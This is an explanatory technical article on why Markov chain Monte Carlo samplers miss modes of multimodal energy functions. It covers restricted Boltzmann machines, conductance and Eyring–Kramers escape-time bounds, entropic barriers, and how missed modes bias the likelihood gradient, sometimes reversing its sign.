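# Why MCMC sampling misses modes of multimodal energy functions, and how missed modes distort likelihood training

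## Energy-based models, their likelihood gradient and the Markov chains that estimate it

An energy-based model is a probability distribution over the possible states of some system, such as all black-and-white images of a given size. An energy function E assigns each state x a number, and the model gives low-energy states high probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ exp(−E(x))

Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add to one; for continuous states, it is an integral instead of a sum. Only differences in energy affect the probabilities. Adding a constant to E changes Z but not p, and a state whose energy is lower by 1 is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

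Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, characterise any energy-based model by its energy, the procedure that samples from it and the method that fits it to data. Researchers usually fit the parameters of E by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible under the model. Each step of the fitting needs samples from the current model, and these come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move at random from state to state. When the energy has several low regions separated by regions of high energy, a chain that starts in one low region can stay there for longer than it is practical to run. The fitting then proceeds without information about the other low regions, which introduces errors into the fitted energy.

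### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Much of the work on this problem uses one small model, the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has m visible units vⱼ, which hold the data (one per pixel, say), and n hidden units hᵢ, which capture dependencies among the visible ones. In the standard version every unit is 0 or 1. Connections run only between the two groups, so the energy is

E(v, h) = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ hᵢ vⱼ − Σⱼ bⱼ vⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ hᵢ

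with weights wᵢⱼ and biases bⱼ and cᵢ. Switching hᵢ from 0 to 1 changes the energy by −(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ + cᵢ), an amount in which no other hidden unit appears. Given the visible units, the hidden units are therefore independent of one another, and the same holds the other way round:

p(hᵢ = 1 | v) = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ + cᵢ)

p(vⱼ = 1 | h) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ hᵢ + bⱼ)

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Summing over the hidden units is also easy. As Fischer and Igel (2014), in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, show, the probability of a visible state is a plain product, Πⱼ exp(bⱼvⱼ) · Πᵢ (1 + exp(cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ)), divided by Z. Everything in that expression is cheap to compute except Z.

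### The likelihood gradient

The log-probability of a state is ln p(x) = −E(x) − ln Z. To raise it by gradient ascent one needs its derivative with respect to each parameter θ. The first term is straightforward. For ln Z, Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, apply the chain rule and then recognise exp(−E(x))/Z as the model's own probability:

∂ ln Z/∂θ = (1/Z) Σₓ exp(−E(x)) · (−∂E(x)/∂θ) = Σₓ p(x) · (−∂E(x)/∂θ)

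The derivative of ln Z is thus an average over the model. Averaging the log-probability over the data to get the log-likelihood L gives

∂L/∂θ = ⟨−∂E/∂θ⟩_data − ⟨−∂E/∂θ⟩_model

The average over the data is called the positive phase, and the average over the model is called the negative phase. For an RBM weight, −∂E/∂wᵢⱼ is hᵢvⱼ, so the gradient is ⟨hᵢvⱼ⟩_data − ⟨hᵢvⱼ⟩_model. This is how often the two units are on together when the visible units hold data and the hidden units are drawn from p(h | v), minus how often they are on together when both layers are sampled from the model.

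Following the gradient lowers the energy at the data, through the positive phase, and raises it wherever the model puts probability, through the negative phase. If the energy were a table with a separate adjustable entry E(x) for every state x, the derivative of L with respect to E(x) would be p(x) − p_data(x), where p_data(x) is the share of the data at x. The energy of x would therefore fall when p_data(x) is larger than p(x), rise when it is smaller, and stay the same when they are equal. Real models have far fewer parameters than states, so a change made for one state also changes the energy of others, but the gradient still combines the same two effects.

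A spurious mode is a low-energy region of the model that matches no data. The positive phase has no examples there, so only the negative phase can raise the energy, and only if its samples include states from that region. El-Yazizi and Koshka (2025), in *Comparison of D-Wave Quantum Annealing and Gibbs Monte Carlo for Sampling*, argue that it therefore matters which low-energy regions a sampler finds, since it has to visit the undesirable ones before training can remove them or reduce their probability.

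The positive phase requires one pass over the data, or over a small batch. The negative phase is a sum over every state of the model. In an RBM, one can sum over one layer analytically, which leaves 2ᵐ or 2ⁿ terms, whichever is smaller. To compute the likelihood exactly in one experiment, Tieleman (2008), in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, used an RBM with only 25 hidden units. That leaves about 34 million terms, and the computation took around two hours. Tieleman's larger models have 500 hidden units, which would leave more than 10¹⁵⁰ terms.

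So practitioners replace the sum with an average over samples. Song and Kingma note that even a single sample from p gives an unbiased estimate, and more samples reduce the noise. But if the samples come from only part of p, drawing more from that part does not bring the average closer to the correct value.

### How a Markov chain produces samples

A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one, through transition probabilities P(x→y). A distribution π is stationary for the chain if one step leaves it unchanged. If a chain on a finite set of states can get from any state to any other and is not periodic, meaning it does not return to a state only at multiples of some interval longer than one step, then its distribution converges to a single stationary distribution from every start. MCMC relies on this theorem. It runs a chain whose stationary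 distribution is the model and keeps the final state as a sample, but the theorem does not give the number of steps needed.

To make the model distribution π stationary, samplers usually satisfy detailed balance, the condition π(x)P(x→y) = π(y)P(y→x) for every pair of states. Under π, as much probability then flows from x to y as from y to x, so no state gains or loses any. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm satisfies this condition by proposing a new state y and accepting it with a probability chosen to balance the two flows. If proposals are symmetric, meaning that the algorithm is as likely to propose y from x as x from y, the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and exp(E(x) − E(y)). The partition function Z cancels, so the algorithm can sample from the model even when Z is impossible to compute. The same formula contributes to missed modes, because the chain accepts a move that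 raises the energy by 10 only about once in 22,000 tries.

Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. It satisfies detailed balance because, for two states x and y that differ only in variable i, both sides of the condition equal p(rest) p(xᵢ | rest) p(yᵢ | rest). In an RBM, the units in each layer are independent given the other layer, so they can be updated together. One step draws the whole hidden layer from p(h | v), then the whole visible layer from p(v | h). A single step can reach any visible state, but Fischer and Igel point out that large weights push the conditional probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes the chain change slowly. For example, a unit whose total input is 10 is set to 0 about once in 22,000 draws.

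For continuous states and a differentiable energy, many researchers use Langevin dynamics, which in Song and Kingma's notation repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xₖ) + ε zₖ

where ε is the step size and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes it as a noisy descent on the energy. The gradient term carries the state downhill, and the noise keeps it from settling at the bottom. As ε shrinks and the number of steps grows, the distribution of the state approaches p, under some regularity conditions. A finite ε introduces an error, which a Metropolis-Hastings acceptance test can remove, though Dai and Du observe that many training methods skip the test and run a fixed number of steps. The update uses only the slope at the current point. A lower region elsewhere has no influence on it until noise has carried the chain over whatever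 lies between.

### Where the chains begin

Running chains to convergence at every parameter update usually takes too much computation, so training methods run them for a fixed number of steps k. At each update, the common loop runs a set of chains for k steps from their starting states, averages −∂E/∂θ over the final states, and uses that average as the negative phase in the parameter update. *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane, 2021) compares three versions of this loop that differ only in the starting states.

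- CD-k (contrastive divergence): start each chain at a data point from the current batch, afresh at every update.
- PCD-k (persistent contrastive divergence): start each chain where it stopped at the previous update.
- Rdm-k (random-start chains): start each chain at a random state, afresh at every update.

The number in each method's name is how many Markov chain steps it runs per parameter update, so CD-1 runs one and PCD-100 runs a hundred. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) used PCD-100 for its main results and repeated the analysis with CD-10 and Rdm-10.

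Starting chains at random points follows the convergence theorem most literally, but k must be large enough for a chain to travel from noise to the model's typical states. Contrastive divergence avoids this requirement by starting chains at data points. Hinton (2002) introduced it in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, both because it takes little computation and because samples from all over the model's distribution vary so much that the noise can obscure the gradient, whereas a data point and its one-step reconstruction are closely matched. Hinton acknowledged that the model might by accident give high probability to distant parts of the space that the chains never visit. He thought this unlikely if the log-probability surface is smooth, and noted that prolonged Gibbs sampling without data could find and eliminate such places. Dai and Du are less optimistic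 about methods of this kind, because minima far from where short chains start are rarely visited and rarely corrected.

Tieleman justified persistent chains by noting that the parameters change only slightly between updates, so a chain that was close to the old model's distribution starts close to the new one's. The method becomes exact as the learning rate goes to zero. *Uniform-in-time convergence bounds for Persistent Contrastive Divergence algorithms* (2025) also recovers the exact gradient in a limit, but notes that interleaving sampling with parameter updates otherwise biases the estimate. In practice, according to Decelle and colleagues, the parameters must change much more slowly than the chains mix. This condition is hard to meet when chains take a very long time to move between low-energy regions, even if each update is small.

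### Modes, barriers and mass

A mode is a region of states around one local minimum of the energy. El-Yazizi and Koshka call it a local valley. One way to draw its boundary is to follow the energy downhill from every state and group the states that reach the same minimum. The barrier is the smallest rise in energy above that minimum that lets a path leave the mode. For example, E(x) = B(x² − 1)² on the real line has minima at −1 and +1, both with energy 0, and any continuous path between them must cross x = 0, where the energy is B. With B = 15, the probability density at x = 0 is about 3.3 million times smaller than at either minimum. A Langevin chain with small steps must pass through this low-density region to change sides, and the time this takes grows roughly exponentially with the barrier.

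The mixing time is the number of steps after which a chain's distribution is close to the model's, whatever the starting state. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. If a chain is certain to still be inside a mode that holds a share s of the model's probability, the distance is at least 1 − s, no matter how thoroughly the chain has explored that mode.

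That share is the mode's mass, the total probability of its states. A deep mode can have less mass than a shallow one. Suppose one mode is a single state at energy −20, with weight e²⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁸, and another consists of a million states at energy −8. Each of those million states has a weight of only about 2,981, but their total weight is about 3.0 × 10⁹, which is 86% of the two modes' combined weight. A search for the lowest energy would find the single deep state and miss the mode with most of the probability.

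Continuous energies allow the same comparison. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, estimates the unnormalised mass m of a mode by treating it as a Gaussian bowl around its minimum x*:

ln m = −E(x*) + (d/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det A

Here d is the number of dimensions and A is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at x*. The first term measures the mode's depth and the last measures its width, since a wider mode has lower curvature and so a smaller determinant. Width matters more as d grows. Doubling a mode's width in each of 100 directions multiplies its mass by 2¹⁰⁰, which offsets a minimum energy about 69 units higher.

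The negative phase weights each mode by its probability mass, so a mode with a thousandth of the probability gets a thousandth of the weight in the average, however deep it is. The number of modes a sampler finds is therefore a poor guide to how much probability it has missed, especially since El-Yazizi and Koshka report that the valleys of trained RBMs differ substantially in width. They defend counting modes on the grounds that low-energy minima often lie at or near a training example. A narrow minimum can therefore matter for what the model has learned about that example, even if it adds little to any average.

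### Support loss and weight misallocation

Let pⱼ be the mass of mode j under the model and qⱼ the probability that the sampler ends up there. Xu studies neural networks trained to sample from a given energy, and measures the missing mass as M = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)₊, where the plus sign means that only undersampled modes count. This sum has two parts, and the same division applies to Markov chains. Modes that the sampler never enters (qⱼ = 0) contribute their whole mass, and this part is support loss. Modes that it reaches too rarely contribute the shortfall pⱼ − qⱼ, and this part is weight misallocation.

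In the pair of modes above, with masses of 14% and 86%, chains that all sit in the deep state lose 86% of the probability through support loss. If half of the chains instead start in each mode and none cross, the samples can be correctly distributed within each mode, but the split between modes is 50 to 50. The missing mass is then 36%, all of it due to misallocation. The chains cannot find the right proportions because only crossings between modes provide information about them.

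*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that Langevin sampling of a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, run to time 100,000, still failed to reproduce their relative masses. Langevin updates use only the gradient of the log-density. Near one component, the log-density is almost exactly the logarithm of that component plus the logarithm of its mixture weight, and the weight term is constant, so it drops out of the gradient. The same kind of error can be visible in samples from trained RBMs. Decelle and colleagues used Rdm-10 to train a model on images of handwritten digits, and its long-run samples contained too many 1s.

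With Gibbs sampling, support loss and weight misallocation differ only in degree. A chain has a positive probability of eventually reaching any state, so qⱼ is never exactly zero, but it can be so small that no chain enters the mode during the whole training run, which in practice is support loss. A perfect sampler can also miss a mode by chance. With 100 independent chains, it will leave a mode of mass 1% empty at about 37% of updates and overfill it at others, and the errors average out. Support loss leaves the mode empty at every update, so no sample from it ever enters the negative phase to raise its energy. Samples do enter under weight misallocation, but the upward push on each mode's energy is too weak or too strong in proportion to the error in its share.

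## Mathematical results on how long a chain takes to leave a mode

A training run gets samples from a second mode only if some chain starts there or crosses into it. Conductance bounds, which apply to any Markov chain, limit how long a crossing takes by comparing the probability inside a region with the flow across its edge. For Langevin dynamics, a more precise formula estimates the crossing time from the shape of the energy.

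### Conductance and the spectral gap

Let S be a set of states, for example one mode, and let π be the model's distribution. The conductance of S is the probability that a chain leaves S in its next step, given that its present state is a draw from π inside S:

Φ(S) = (1/π(S)) Σ π(x) P(x→y), summed over x in S and y outside S

The conductance of the whole chain, Φ*, is the smallest Φ(S) among sets that hold at most half of the probability. Tosh, in *Mixing Rates for the Gibbs Sampler over Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, uses it to bound the mixing time τ, counting a total variation distance below 1/4 as close enough:

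τ ≥ 1/(4Φ*)

The bound follows from a short argument.

1. At equilibrium, the probability that a chain is in S at one step and outside it at the next is π(S)Φ(S), and this is the same at every step.
2. A chain that starts in S and is outside after t steps must have left at least once. If its start is a draw from π inside S, the probability of this is at most tΦ(S).
3. After t steps, the chain is therefore still in S, or back in it, with probability at least 1 − tΦ(S). The model gives S a probability of at most 1/2, so the total variation distance is at least 1/2 − tΦ(S).
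4. That distance can fall below 1/4 only once t exceeds 1/(4Φ(S)).

If the chain moves only between neighbouring states, it can leave S only from the states at the edge of S. The flow out of S in one step is at most the probability of that edge, so Φ(S) is at most π(edge)/π(S). If the edge holds a millionth of the probability and S holds half, Φ(S) is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the mixing time is at least 125,000 steps, however quickly the chain explores the inside of S.

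Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025), in *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*, extend this argument to chains that occasionally make long jumps. They cut the space through the deepest part of the low-probability valley between two modes. They then split the flow across the cut into flow from nearby states, which is small because those states have little probability, and flow from distant states, which is small because a long enough jump is unlikely. In many problems both parts shrink exponentially as the dimension grows. Giving up detailed balance does not help if the moves stay local. By a theorem of Kac, a chain returns to a set A once every 1/π(A) steps on average, where π(A) is the probability of A. If every crossing passes through a layer that holds a millionth of the probability, the chain visits that layer once in a million steps on average.

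The spectral gap measures the same slowness through the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition probabilities. The largest eigenvalue is 1. The gap is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the others, and in the long run the distance to π shrinks by a factor of about 1 − gap per step. For a reversible chain, which is one that satisfies detailed balance, the two measures constrain each other. Write λ₂ for the second-largest eigenvalue and κ for the smallest value of Φ(S)/π(Sᶜ) over all sets S, where Sᶜ is the set of states outside S. Then

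κ²/8 ≤ 1 − λ₂ ≤ κ

The gap is at most 1 − λ₂, so one badly connected region is enough to make it small. In *Conditions for Rapid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering on Multimodal Distributions*, Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009) call mixing "torpid" if the gap shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem and "rapid" if it shrinks only polynomially. Their theorems give conditions under which tempering, which also runs chains on flattened versions of the distribution, mixes rapidly.

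### Langevin dynamics and the height of the pass

With very small steps, the Langevin update follows a continuous random path, and one update with step size s advances time by s²/2. Let x\* be the minimum where the path starts and y\* another minimum. Every continuous route between them climbs and then descends. The route with the lowest highest point crosses a saddle z\*, where the energy falls in one direction and rises in all the others, like a mountain pass. Arrhenius' law gives the average time to reach y\*:

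mean time ≈ C · exp(E(z\*) − E(x\*))

A barrier of 10 therefore multiplies the time by about 22,000, and a barrier of 20 multiplies it by about 4.9 × 10⁸. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the proofs. One of them explains the exponential by dividing time into equal intervals. In each interval, the path has about the same small probability p of crossing the pass, and if it fails, it falls back towards the minimum and starts again, so it needs about 1/p attempts on average.

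The Eyring–Kramers formula also supplies the constant C:

mean time ≈ (2π/|λ₁(z\*)|) · √( |det H(z\*)| / det H(x\*) ) · exp(E(z\*) − E(x\*))

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, and λ₁(z\*) is its one negative eigenvalue at the saddle, which measures how sharply the energy falls on either side of the saddle along the route. The determinants measure the curvature at the saddle relative to the curvature at the starting minimum. The time is shorter when the saddle is broad, meaning that the energy has low curvature in the directions across the route, and longer when the starting minimum is broad.

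For the earlier double well, E(x) = B(x² − 1)², the second derivative is 8B at each minimum and −4B at the top of the barrier, so the mean time is about (1.11/B)eᴮ. With B = 15, this is about 240,000 time units. At a step size of 0.05, a Langevin chain would need about 190 million updates to change sides once.

The formula becomes exact in the limit where the noise is weak compared with the differences in energy. Berglund notes that a full proof for more than one dimension came only in 2004. In the same weak-noise limit, the time to leave a mode has an exponential distribution, so a chain that has already spent a long time in a mode is no closer to leaving it than one that has just arrived. In a run that lasts a tenth of the mean exit time, the chain has about a 10% chance of leaving the mode.

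### Gibbs sampling when variables are correlated

Gibbs sampling has no slope to follow, but strong correlations trap it in the same way. Take two binary variables with

p(00) = p(11) = (1 − ε)/2 and p(01) = p(10) = ε/2

where ε is a small probability. The modes are 00 and 11. A sweep redraws x₁ given x₂ and then x₂ given the new x₁, and each redraw makes the two variables agree with probability 1 − ε. Starting from 00, there are two ways for x₂ to finish the sweep at 1:

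- x₁ changes to 1, with probability ε, and x₂ follows it, with probability 1 − ε.
- x₁ stays at 0, with probability 1 − ε, and x₂ changes anyway, with probability ε. The state is now 01, and the next sweep almost always brings x₁ across too.

One sweep therefore changes the mode with probability 2ε(1 − ε). With ε = 10⁻⁴, a change takes about 5,000 sweeps on average, and a run of 100 sweeps has a 98% chance of containing none. The set of states with x₂ = 0 has a conductance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, so by the conductance bound the mixing time is at least 1,250 sweeps. An exact calculation gives about 1,730. The energy of the mixed states 01 and 10 is ln 9,999 ≈ 9.2 higher than that of the modes.

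Drawing the two variables together would avoid the slowness, because each joint draw is an independent sample from p. The chain is slow because each redraw conditions on a variable that still has its old value. With many correlated variables, a variable that changes alone usually changes back when it is next redrawn, because many of the others still have their old values.

Roussel, Cocco and Monasson (2021), in *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, calculate the effect in the Curie–Weiss model, in which N variables with values −1 or +1 all attract one another equally. Let m be the average of the variables and w² the strength of the attraction. The relevant quantity is the free energy per variable,

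f(m) = −w²m²/2 − S(m)

where the first term is the energy per variable and S(m) is the logarithm of the number of states with average m, divided by N. When w² is greater than 1, f has two equal minima at ±m\* and a maximum between them at m = 0. A chain that flips one variable at a time takes a time of order exp(NΔf) to change sides, where Δf = f(0) − f(m\*). For w² = 2, Δf is about 0.33. The exponential factor is then about 700 for 20 variables and about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for 100.

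Alternating Gibbs sampling in an RBM redraws a whole layer at once, but the time it takes to leave a mode can still grow with the same exponent as when variables flip one at a time. Roussel and colleagues showed this for an RBM with a single continuous hidden unit that reproduces the Curie–Weiss model exactly, by working out the most probable path from one mode to the other. The climb to m = 0 has a probability of about exp(−NΔf), and the descent on the far side adds nothing to the exponent to leading order. Redrawing the layer changes its average m only slightly, because the hidden unit's new value lies close to w times the current m, with a small random deviation, and the next visible layer is drawn given that value.

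They also tried redrawing hidden units from their distribution with the visible layer summed out. In the Curie–Weiss case, this changes the mode half of the time. In a model with several stored patterns, redrawing two hidden units together lets the chain visit every pattern if each pattern strongly activates only one hidden unit. The same distribution over visible states can also be represented with each pattern activating all the hidden units, and then the chain gets stuck again.

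### Barrier height, depth and the number of ways in

The Eyring–Kramers formula makes it possible to separate three properties of the energy that can each cause a sampler to miss a mode.

A high barrier slows crossings in both directions. Raising the barrier by 5 without changing either minimum multiplies the crossing time each way by e⁵ ≈ 148. The change hardly affects the mass of either mode, so a mode with half of the probability can be as hard to reach as one with a thousandth.

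A mode's depth affects how long chains take to leave it, but not how easily they enter it. If its minimum falls by 5 and the pass stays where it is, chains take 148 times as long to leave. Width has a similar effect. The formula can be rearranged to give the exit time as the mode's unnormalised mass, in the same Gaussian approximation that Xu uses, times a factor that depends only on the pass. This is how chains at equilibrium spend the right share of time in each mode. In a run of limited length, however, a chain that enters a heavy mode may never leave to sample the lighter ones.

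The third property is how many starting points lead into a mode. Łatuszyński and colleagues call the points that lead downhill to a mode's minimum its basin of attraction. A short chain from a random start tends to settle in the mode whose basin it started in, so the chains' initial distribution over modes reflects the sizes of the basins, which can differ greatly from the modes' probability masses. In the earlier example, one mode is a single deep state and the other is a million shallower states with 86% of the probability. If 99.9% of random starting states lead downhill to the deep state, 100 random-start chains will all miss the wide mode at first about 90% of the time. They soon reach it if the barrier between the two modes is low, but miss it for the whole run if the barrier is high.

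### Barriers of entropy

A region can also trap a chain without an energy barrier, if few moves lead out of it. For example, two sets might each contain 1,000 states, all with the same energy. At each step, the chain takes one of 1,000 options at random. From all but one state in each set, 999 options lead to the other states in the set and the last leaves the chain where it is. From the remaining state, the last option leads to the other set instead. At equilibrium within a set, the chain is at this exit state with probability 1/1,000 and then crosses with probability 1/1,000. The conductance is therefore 10⁻⁶, and a crossing takes about a million steps on average.

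Such obstacles are called entropic because they come from the number of states rather than their energies. *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions* (2020) describes the continuous version as a narrow and possibly twisted ridge between two regions. The ridge becomes harder to find as the dimension grows, because a random walk can go in more wrong directions. The Eyring–Kramers formula includes a mild form of this effect. If a pass has four times the curvature of the starting minimum in each of ten directions, the crossing time increases by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, which is equivalent to raising the barrier by about 7.

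Entropy can even trap a chain when the energy has only one minimum. Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, illustrate this with states on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions. Let t be the cosine of the angle between the state and a fixed target direction, and let the energy be −1.05nt³. The energy falls steadily as t rises towards 1, so no hill stands in the way. But almost all of the sphere's surface lies near t = 0, and the area at a given t shrinks roughly as (1 − t²)^(n/2). Combining the two effects, the logarithm of the probability at t, divided by n, is about

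1.05t³ + ½ ln(1 − t²)

This is 0 at t = 0, falls to about −0.020 near t = 0.37 and rises to about 0.030 near t = 0.76. With n = 1,000, the region around t = 0.76 has roughly 10¹³ times as much probability as the region around t = 0, which in turn has roughly 700 million times as much as the region around t = 0.37. A random start has t close to 0, where random moves push the chain back towards the crowded region more strongly than the slope pulls it forward.

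Bandeira and colleagues prove that, in certain regression models, common local methods can need exponentially many steps to enter the region with almost all of the probability. Their results assume a badly chosen starting point and steps too short to jump over the region in between, which holds little probability. For related models, earlier work guarantees polynomial time from a good starting point. The energy function in this example has only one local minimum, so counting local minima would not reveal that a chain can get stuck.

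### Theorems for restricted Boltzmann machines

Tosh proved both a guarantee of fast mixing and an example of slow mixing for alternating Gibbs sampling in an RBM. For the guarantee, add up the absolute values of the weights attached to each unit, and let a be the largest total in the hidden layer and b the largest in the visible layer. If ab < 4, then with n visible units

τ ≤ 1 + ln(4n)/(ln 4 − ln ab)

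whatever the biases. The proof runs two copies of the chain from different states with shared random numbers. On average, one step multiplies the number of visible units on which they differ by at most ab/4, so the copies soon coincide and the starting state no longer matters.

The condition is very strict for models of practical size. In an RBM with 784 visible units (one per pixel of a 28 × 28 image) and 500 hidden units, if all weights had the same absolute value, that value would have to be below about 0.0032.

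For the slow example, Tosh chooses a state in which half the units of each layer are on. He sets a weight to +r if it joins two units with the same value in that state and to −r otherwise, with all biases zero. The chosen state and its exact opposite have the same energy and are the two lowest minima. With 100 units in each layer and r ≈ 0.69, each unit in these states receives an input of about 35 favouring its current value. The chance that any unit changes in a step is less than 2 × 10⁻¹³, and the conductance bound gives a mixing time of at least 1.4 × 10¹² steps.

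Kwon, Qin and colleagues (2024) found the exact boundary between fast and slow mixing for a simpler family in *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. Both layers have n units, the biases are zero and every weight equals c/n. If a fraction x of one layer is on, each unit in the other layer turns on with probability σ(cx). For large n, the chain therefore stays close to the deterministic sequence x, σ(cx), σ(cσ(cx)) and so on. Whether this sequence settles depends on which side of about −5.87 c falls.

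| Value of c | Behaviour of the sequence | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|
| Above −5.87 | Converges to one fixed value | At most of order log n |
| About −5.87 (the threshold) | Converges, but slowly | Polynomial in n, at most of order n⁵ |
| Below −5.87 | Alternates between two values | At least exp(ψn)/8, with ψ > 0 depending on c |

Below the threshold, each layer suppresses the other and two modes appear. At c = −8, one mode has about 3% of the visible units and 44% of the hidden units on, and the other has these shares reversed. With 500 units per layer, the threshold corresponds to small weights, about −0.012 each, which slow the chain only because so many act together.

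No positive value of c causes slow mixing in this family. In *Rapid Mixing in Positively Weighted Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Feng, Guo and Yang (2026) extend this result to a much wider class, in which every non-zero weight is at least some constant c > 0 and no bias is negative. The mixing time is then at most of order (log n)^C, where n is now the total number of units and C depends on c. The weights have no upper limit and need not be equal. A more general version of the theorem also allows negative biases that stay above −c/2 by a fixed margin. Feng, Guo and Yang also point out that with negative weights, mixing can take exponential time and sampling is NP-hard in the worst case, so changing the algorithm is unlikely to help with every such model.

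The condition on the biases makes this result compatible with the two modes of the Curie–Weiss model, whose variables also attract one another. When units are 0 or 1, a positive weight lowers the energy if both units are on but not if both are off, so only one mode forms if nothing else favours the off state. When units are −1 or +1, a positive weight lowers the energy in both cases. Rewriting such a model with 0s and 1s gives each unit a bias of minus half the sum of its weights, which is far below the permitted range when a unit has many connections. The theorem rarely covers trained RBMs, because they usually have weights of both signs and because images with mostly dark pixels tend to produce negative biases.

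### Limits of worst-case bounds for trained models

Most trained RBMs have weights that are too large for Tosh's guarantee and do not follow the special patterns of the slow examples. Those examples prove that certain weights produce very long mixing times, but not that training leads to such weights. The barrier heights and mixing times of a trained model therefore have to be measured.

Knowing that the escape time grows exponentially is also of little use for a model of a given size unless the rate is known. In the Curie–Weiss model, lowering w² from 2 to 1.21 reduces Δf from 0.33 to about 0.026. With 100 variables, this reduces the exponential factor from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to about 14, even though the escape time grows exponentially with N in both cases.

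The mixing time is also measured from the worst starting state, which training rarely uses. In the two-variable example, starting half of the chains at 00 and half at 11 gives exactly the right distribution after one sweep, despite the mixing time of about 1,730. Roussel and colleagues similarly point out that contrastive divergence and its persistent version can start chains in different minima near the training data, so they may sample those minima well even if no chain travels between them. Starting near the data does not help with a spurious mode, because no data point lies there.

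The mixing time does not measure the error in the negative phase. A mode with a probability of 10⁻¹² can make the mixing time enormous, because a chain that starts in it may stay there, yet leaving that mode out barely changes any average. Conversely, a chain can count as mixed under a total variation threshold of 1/4 while it still misses a mode with 20% of the probability.

The training data also affect how long a chain stays in a mode. When Roussel and colleagues trained an RBM only on handwritten 0s and 1s, alternating Gibbs sampling produced good images but stayed with the digit it started from. To turn a 0 into a 1, many hidden units would have had to change together. RBMs trained on all ten digits move between 0 and 1 because the other digits provide low-energy states along the way.

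## Exact calculation of the gradient error when a mode is missed

Chains that stay in a few modes for a whole training run still supply samples, and the training loop averages over them as if they came from the whole model. The resulting error in the gradient does not depend on why the chains became stuck. If they sample the modes they do reach perfectly, a short calculation gives the error exactly. (Chains too short to settle even within one mode add a further bias.)

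### The error in the negative phase

Let S be the set of modes that the chains cover, and let ω be its mass under the model, so that the missed modes have mass 1 − ω. For one parameter θ, write f(x) = −∂E(x)/∂θ for the quantity that the negative phase averages. For an RBM weight, f is hᵢvⱼ. Let f_S be the model's average of f over the states in S, f_M its average over the missed modes, and f_D the average over the data. The correct negative phase is

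⟨f⟩_model = ω f_S + (1 − ω) f_M

The chains give f_S instead, so the error in the negative phase is

f_S − ⟨f⟩_model = (1 − ω)(f_S − f_M)

The gradient is the positive phase minus the negative phase, so an error in the negative phase causes a gradient error of the same size and opposite sign. If a parameter's f has the same average inside and outside S, missing the mode causes no error in that parameter's gradient. For an RBM weight, f is 0 or 1, so the size of the error is at most the missed mass 1 − ω.

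The error is slightly different for importance sampling, which weights each sample by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the sampler. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) derives it for normalizing flows, neural networks that turn random noise into samples of known probability. If the weights use the correct Z, the estimate is ω f_S, which leaves out the missed modes' whole contribution, (1 − ω) f_M. A plain average over chains divides by the number of samples, which in effect spreads the missing probability over S.

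### Updates with the wrong sign

Suppose the chains cover modes with 60% of the model's probability, where f averages 0.2, and miss one mode with the other 40%, where f averages 0.9. In the data, f averages 0.3. The correct negative phase is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, so the true gradient is 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18 and training should lower θ. The chains give a negative phase of 0.2, so the estimated gradient is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.10 and training raises θ.

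Raising θ adds probability to the mode that no chain samples. A mode's unnormalised mass is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over its states. The derivative of the log of this mass with respect to θ is the average of f within the mode, just as the derivative of ln Z is the average of f under the whole model. The log-odds of the missed mode against S therefore rise by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per unit of θ. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update raises θ by 0.01, so if the averages stayed the same, 100 updates would raise the missed mode's probability from 40% to 57%. The gradient estimate would stay constant throughout, because f_D − f_S does not contain ω.

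The estimate has the wrong sign whenever f_D lies between f_S and the correct model average. With the averages above, this happens as soon as the chains miss more than a seventh of the probability. A wrong sign also becomes more likely as the fit improves, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the model average approaches the data average, but the size of the error stays at (1 − ω)(f_M − f_S) for as long as the chains miss the mode. Training therefore cannot settle at the maximum of the likelihood. It settles, if at all, where f_S = f_D, so that the average over the covered modes alone equals the data average.

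Koshka and Novotny (2019) make the same argument without the formula in *Towards Sampling from Nondirected Probabilistic Graphical models using a D-Wave Quantum Annealer*. They write that if a sampler consistently misses valleys that contribute much to Z, training follows a wrong trajectory and the final model gives high probability to the wrong states.

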